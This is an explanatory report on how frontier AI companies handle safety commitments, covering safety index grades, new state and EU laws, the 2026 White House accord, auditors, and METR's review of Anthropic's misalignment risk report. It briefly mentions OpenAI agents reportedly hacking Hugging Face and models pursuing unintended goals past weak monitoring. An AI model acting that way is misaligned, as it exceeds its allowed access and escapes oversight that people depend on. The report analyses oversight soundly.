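*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a WBUR report carried by American public radio on 7 July, covered the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the index regularly. Seven outside reviewers used 37 indicators in six areas to grade nine companies, relying mainly on public documents, research and journalism. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

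Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with a C each, and Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed. On safety frameworks alone, grades ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, in some cases by making the pledge depend on competitors' actions. It found that several companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

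The grades involve a lot of judgment. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. It also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their model weights, since customers can add their own safeguards.

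These criticisms matter more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, because a reader who distrusts the panel can still compare the old and new versions of a framework to see whether the company removed a pledge.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a company broke the Seoul commitments concerned a late report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In early April, a Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, three weeks after the release. The card did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, and more detailed safety results came later.

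On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, who accused Google of failing to honor the commitments. The signatories included Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights online, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary. They wanted Google to say when it would publish safety reports for future models and to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

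The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The parliamentarians objected to when Google published its results, while Google defended its testing. The Seoul text requires risk assessment before deployment and public transparency about it, but it sets no deadline for a report and does not define deployment. Google could therefore claim to have followed the wording, even though people used the model for weeks before they could read about its risks. The report was late by any ordinary standard, but the dates don't show whether Google had finished its tests by 25 March. The British government gave no verdict when asked about the case in parliament.

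### How the law changed the status of frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework. Before the law took effect, a company that ignored its framework risked only its reputation. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, and SB 53 has also inspired legislation in Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

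The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Developers that don't sign must show compliance in other ways. Those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. The AI Office may therefore see more than the public does. OpenAI, for example, describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a public summary of the framework it maintains under the code.

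When a framework has legal force, precise wording is more useful to outsiders but riskier for companies. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53. It will be hard to fine a company for not taking a step it promised only to "consider", so companies may now have a reason to promise less. New York's law partly counters this by requiring developers to describe their testing "in detail". Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

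Revisions should at least become easier to trace. OpenAI has committed to publish material changes to its legal framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. But the commitment does not cover its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) says remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also published a compliance framework in December 2025, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company with two documents can probably withdraw a promise from its voluntary framework without changing the one it has offered to regulators.

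## Company positions on self-regulation and outside verification

California can now fine an AI company for breaking its own safety framework, but someone still has to verify whether it did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta have all voluntarily agreed to let the US government test or review their models. They disagree much more about checks required by law. They also differ on what a check means, which can be a test of what a model can do or an audit of whether a company's controls work and whether it keeps its promises.

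### The case for industry-led rules

In a July 2026 essay, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis argued that rapid progress required a new way of testing frontier models that was "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous", according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson gave the argument about speed some support in September, when he said that technological advances and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

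But voluntary rules have been slow too. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI promised the White House outside red-teaming, but they took more than three years to set a date for hiring an auditor. A law can also require testing and leave the details to a body that updates them.

Companies also know their own systems better than any official does. The 2026 Joint Commitment states that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get into. The Frontier Model Forum pools its members' knowledge to work on safety standards and evaluations.

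But a company can know about a danger and fail to act on it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. Companies are also partly responsible for how little outsiders know. According to Tech Policy Press' *The White House wants to vet AI models*, AI labs often deny full access to evaluators they have no relationship with.

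OpenAI revised its voluntary framework in April 2025 and Anthropic revised its own in February 2026, both citing less careful rivals. The freedom to revise lets a company replace a bad test quickly, but also drop a promise that has become burdensome. Legal duties can still allow revision, since OpenAI can change its legally required framework as long as it publishes its reasons.

Consistency is probably the industry's best practical argument, because one set of rules would save a company from running several reporting systems for the same incident. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the 2026 Joint Commitment as an accord "that the whole industry could come to". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington policy institute CSIS, shows how much existing rules differ. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California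 and the EU's code of practice set deadlines that depend on the incident's severity.

Voluntary pledges have not produced one set of rules either. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles in December 2026. These ten principles for responsible AI followed a meeting with King Charles III. Microsoft had not signed the American accord two months earlier. Uniform rules can also favor the companies that helped write them. In August 2026, when the US government discussed its framework for reviewing models, only a handful of companies were present, a source told Fortune. Smaller and open-source developers feared that such frameworks could entrench the largest firms.

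Finally, voluntary rules can serve as a trial run for law. The White House described the September 2023 version of its commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". The six companies that signed the 2026 Joint Commitment agreed that it might make sense to codify its steps over time. California's law is good evidence for this, since it requires safety frameworks, which companies had first developed voluntarily.

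Legislators can learn from a trial run only if they can see the results, and the public record on the 2023 commitments had too little detail to show what most companies had done. The companies also haven't said when the trial should end. Trump still opposed federal legislation when the companies signed the accord, according to Duball, so it was unlikely to become law.

### Voluntary tests and binding audits

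Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let a US government institute test their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026 with the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026). Meta joined the voluntary framework for government review that August. These arrangements let officials examine models before their public release.

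Hassabis's July essay went further by proposing a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. On 14 September CNN reported that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The essay had prompted the talks, which began before that month's public alarm about AI safety.

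FINRA is private, but its power comes from the law. Firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA. If AI companies could join or leave their standards body freely, a company that failed a test could release its model anyway. Rubio-Licht similarly argues that evaluations become symbolic unless failing one forces the company to fix the model or hold it back.

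Politico reported on 15 September 2026 that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. This is much stronger than support for voluntary testing, because OpenAI could not end a legally required arrangement when it became inconvenient. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that the revised bill would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. The bill had not become law by early December.

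Anthropic's position is less clear. By mid-September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so that they could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". This comes closest to outside verification of all the companies' proposals, because the teams would check each company's conduct as well as its models.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that under the bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it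 would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

A reasonable argument against licences is that few people can evaluate frontier models, and a slow licensing system could leave even fewer available. But licences would help keep out evaluators who lack the skill or independence to challenge a company. Amodei's proposal for deep access would be much less useful if unqualified people got that access.

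Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, suggested in September that leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. Competitors have the expertise and a strong motive to find faults. They also have a motive to exaggerate those faults or learn a rival's secrets, so someone neutral would still have to judge the results.

| Company | Voluntary checks accepted | Position on checks required by law |
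|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Government testing (2024); auditor under the 2026 Joint Commitment | Backed the FRONTIER Act in September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Government testing (2024); auditor under the 2026 Joint Commitment | Circulated its own bill, which leaked in October 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Government testing (May 2026); auditor under the 2026 Joint Commitment, which Google signed | Proposed a standards body in July 2026; unclear whether it supports compulsory audits |
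| Microsoft | Government testing (May 2026) | Unclear |
| Meta | Government review (August 2026); auditor under the 2026 Joint Commitment | Accepted in September 2026 that the accord's steps might later become law |

### The 2026 Joint Commitment

Meta had more influence on the September accord than the table suggests. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg came up with the idea after talking to Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

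Six company leaders signed the one-page document with Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Stan calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for AI, while other reports call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

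Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord at length. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
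2. Empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. Give an independent committee of the board the job of overseeing this work and receiving reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The third point calls for an outsider to check a company's controls, which neither earlier set of commitments required. But its wording is narrow enough that an auditor could find that the controls work as intended even if they were designed to do too little. The accord's four points also set no risk thresholds and include no promise to withhold a dangerous model, so they don't replace the Seoul commitments.

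The companies and the White House announced no way to enforce the accord to "self-police" AI development. Trump called it "morally binding", said a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise", and promised to name someone to oversee it, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). They noted that the companies had already promised some of its steps or were taking them in some form.

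Experts disagreed about whether the accord was a good start. Shri Narayanan, a computer engineer at the University of Southern California, told the AP that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. In a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step, but one that left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies could reduce the risks.

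Pascal's objection is strongest where safety requires a company to spend money or delay its work. A company might well honor a moral obligation to undergo an audit that takes a few days, but it would be more tempted to break that obligation if the audit could delay a major release. The public also had doubts. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken less than two weeks before the signing, about 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

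The White House also has close ties to some of the signatories. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with Trump. This makes moral pressure from the president a weak substitute for an independent enforcer, though it doesn't show that the administration would overlook a breach.

### Auditors by the end of December

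The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each of the six companies committed to do.

By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

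*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor, which first reported the deadlines, as writing that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord. The deadlines make part of the accord checkable, because on 1 January anyone will be able to ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that can't will have missed the deadline. But there is no penalty for missing it and no date by which an auditor must finish any work.

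The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, so the auditors may at first have few standards to audit against. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the companies haven't defined the "critical areas" that their controls will monitor.

Each company is to hire its own auditor, so it will presumably choose and pay that auditor. Large companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors need licences, follow common standards and publish an opinion. It is unknown whether anyone can reject an AI company's choice of auditor, what standards the auditors will use, or whether the public will see their findings. The accord names only the board committee as a recipient.

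How much the auditors can find will depend on what they are allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It also sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous verification that would hold up even against deception. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor for work at any of these levels, or below the lowest.

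According to Faisal, the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. This could spare the government six separate conversations, but the Forum's members and the accord's signatories differ. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord, while Nvidia and xAI were not among the Forum's six members in 2024.

### What outsiders found when companies let them in

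METR has already done something close to an audit of Anthropic. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low. METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right.

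METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This makes the conclusion less reassuring for later models, which are likely to be more capable. METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion even if the models had been more dangerous.

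METR based some of its criticism on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is strong evidence for giving auditors access to confidential material. The public has to trust METR's account of the examples, though METR's willingness to criticize a company that had given it access is a reason to do so.

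The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) is the broadest attempt to find out whether companies fix the problems that outside evaluators find. It covers 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The study classified 211 of the findings as possible safety hazards under the developers' own frameworks, and 179 of these met its criteria for significant risk.

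For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the paper identified no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public. To count, a response had to be a concrete step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. The paper documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, but only one case involved binding action.

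The 86% figure shows how seldom the public can confirm a repair. It doesn't mean that companies ignored 154 dangers, because a company may fix a flaw quietly, to avoid embarrassment or to avoid helping attackers, or fix it without crediting the outsider who found it. Many of the evaluations were also not audits commissioned by the companies, which might respond more readily to auditors they hired.

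Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. Bogen wanted common ways of measuring risk, channels for reporting failed checks to outsiders, and a duty to fix the problems testers find. Companies promised to fix problems in the 2026 Joint Commitment, but the accord gives outsiders no way to confirm that they have.

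Outside checks also depend on what employees may tell the checkers. This became an issue at OpenAI on 9 October, when the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

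The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the reason given was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a legitimate policy in a way that frightens other staff. An outsider would need to see the messages and the policy to judge who is right. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator have good reason to say less. CSIS found that most of the frontier AI rules it compared protect whistleblowers but that the Seoul commitments do not. None of the four points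 of the 2026 Joint Commitment protects staff who speak to auditors.
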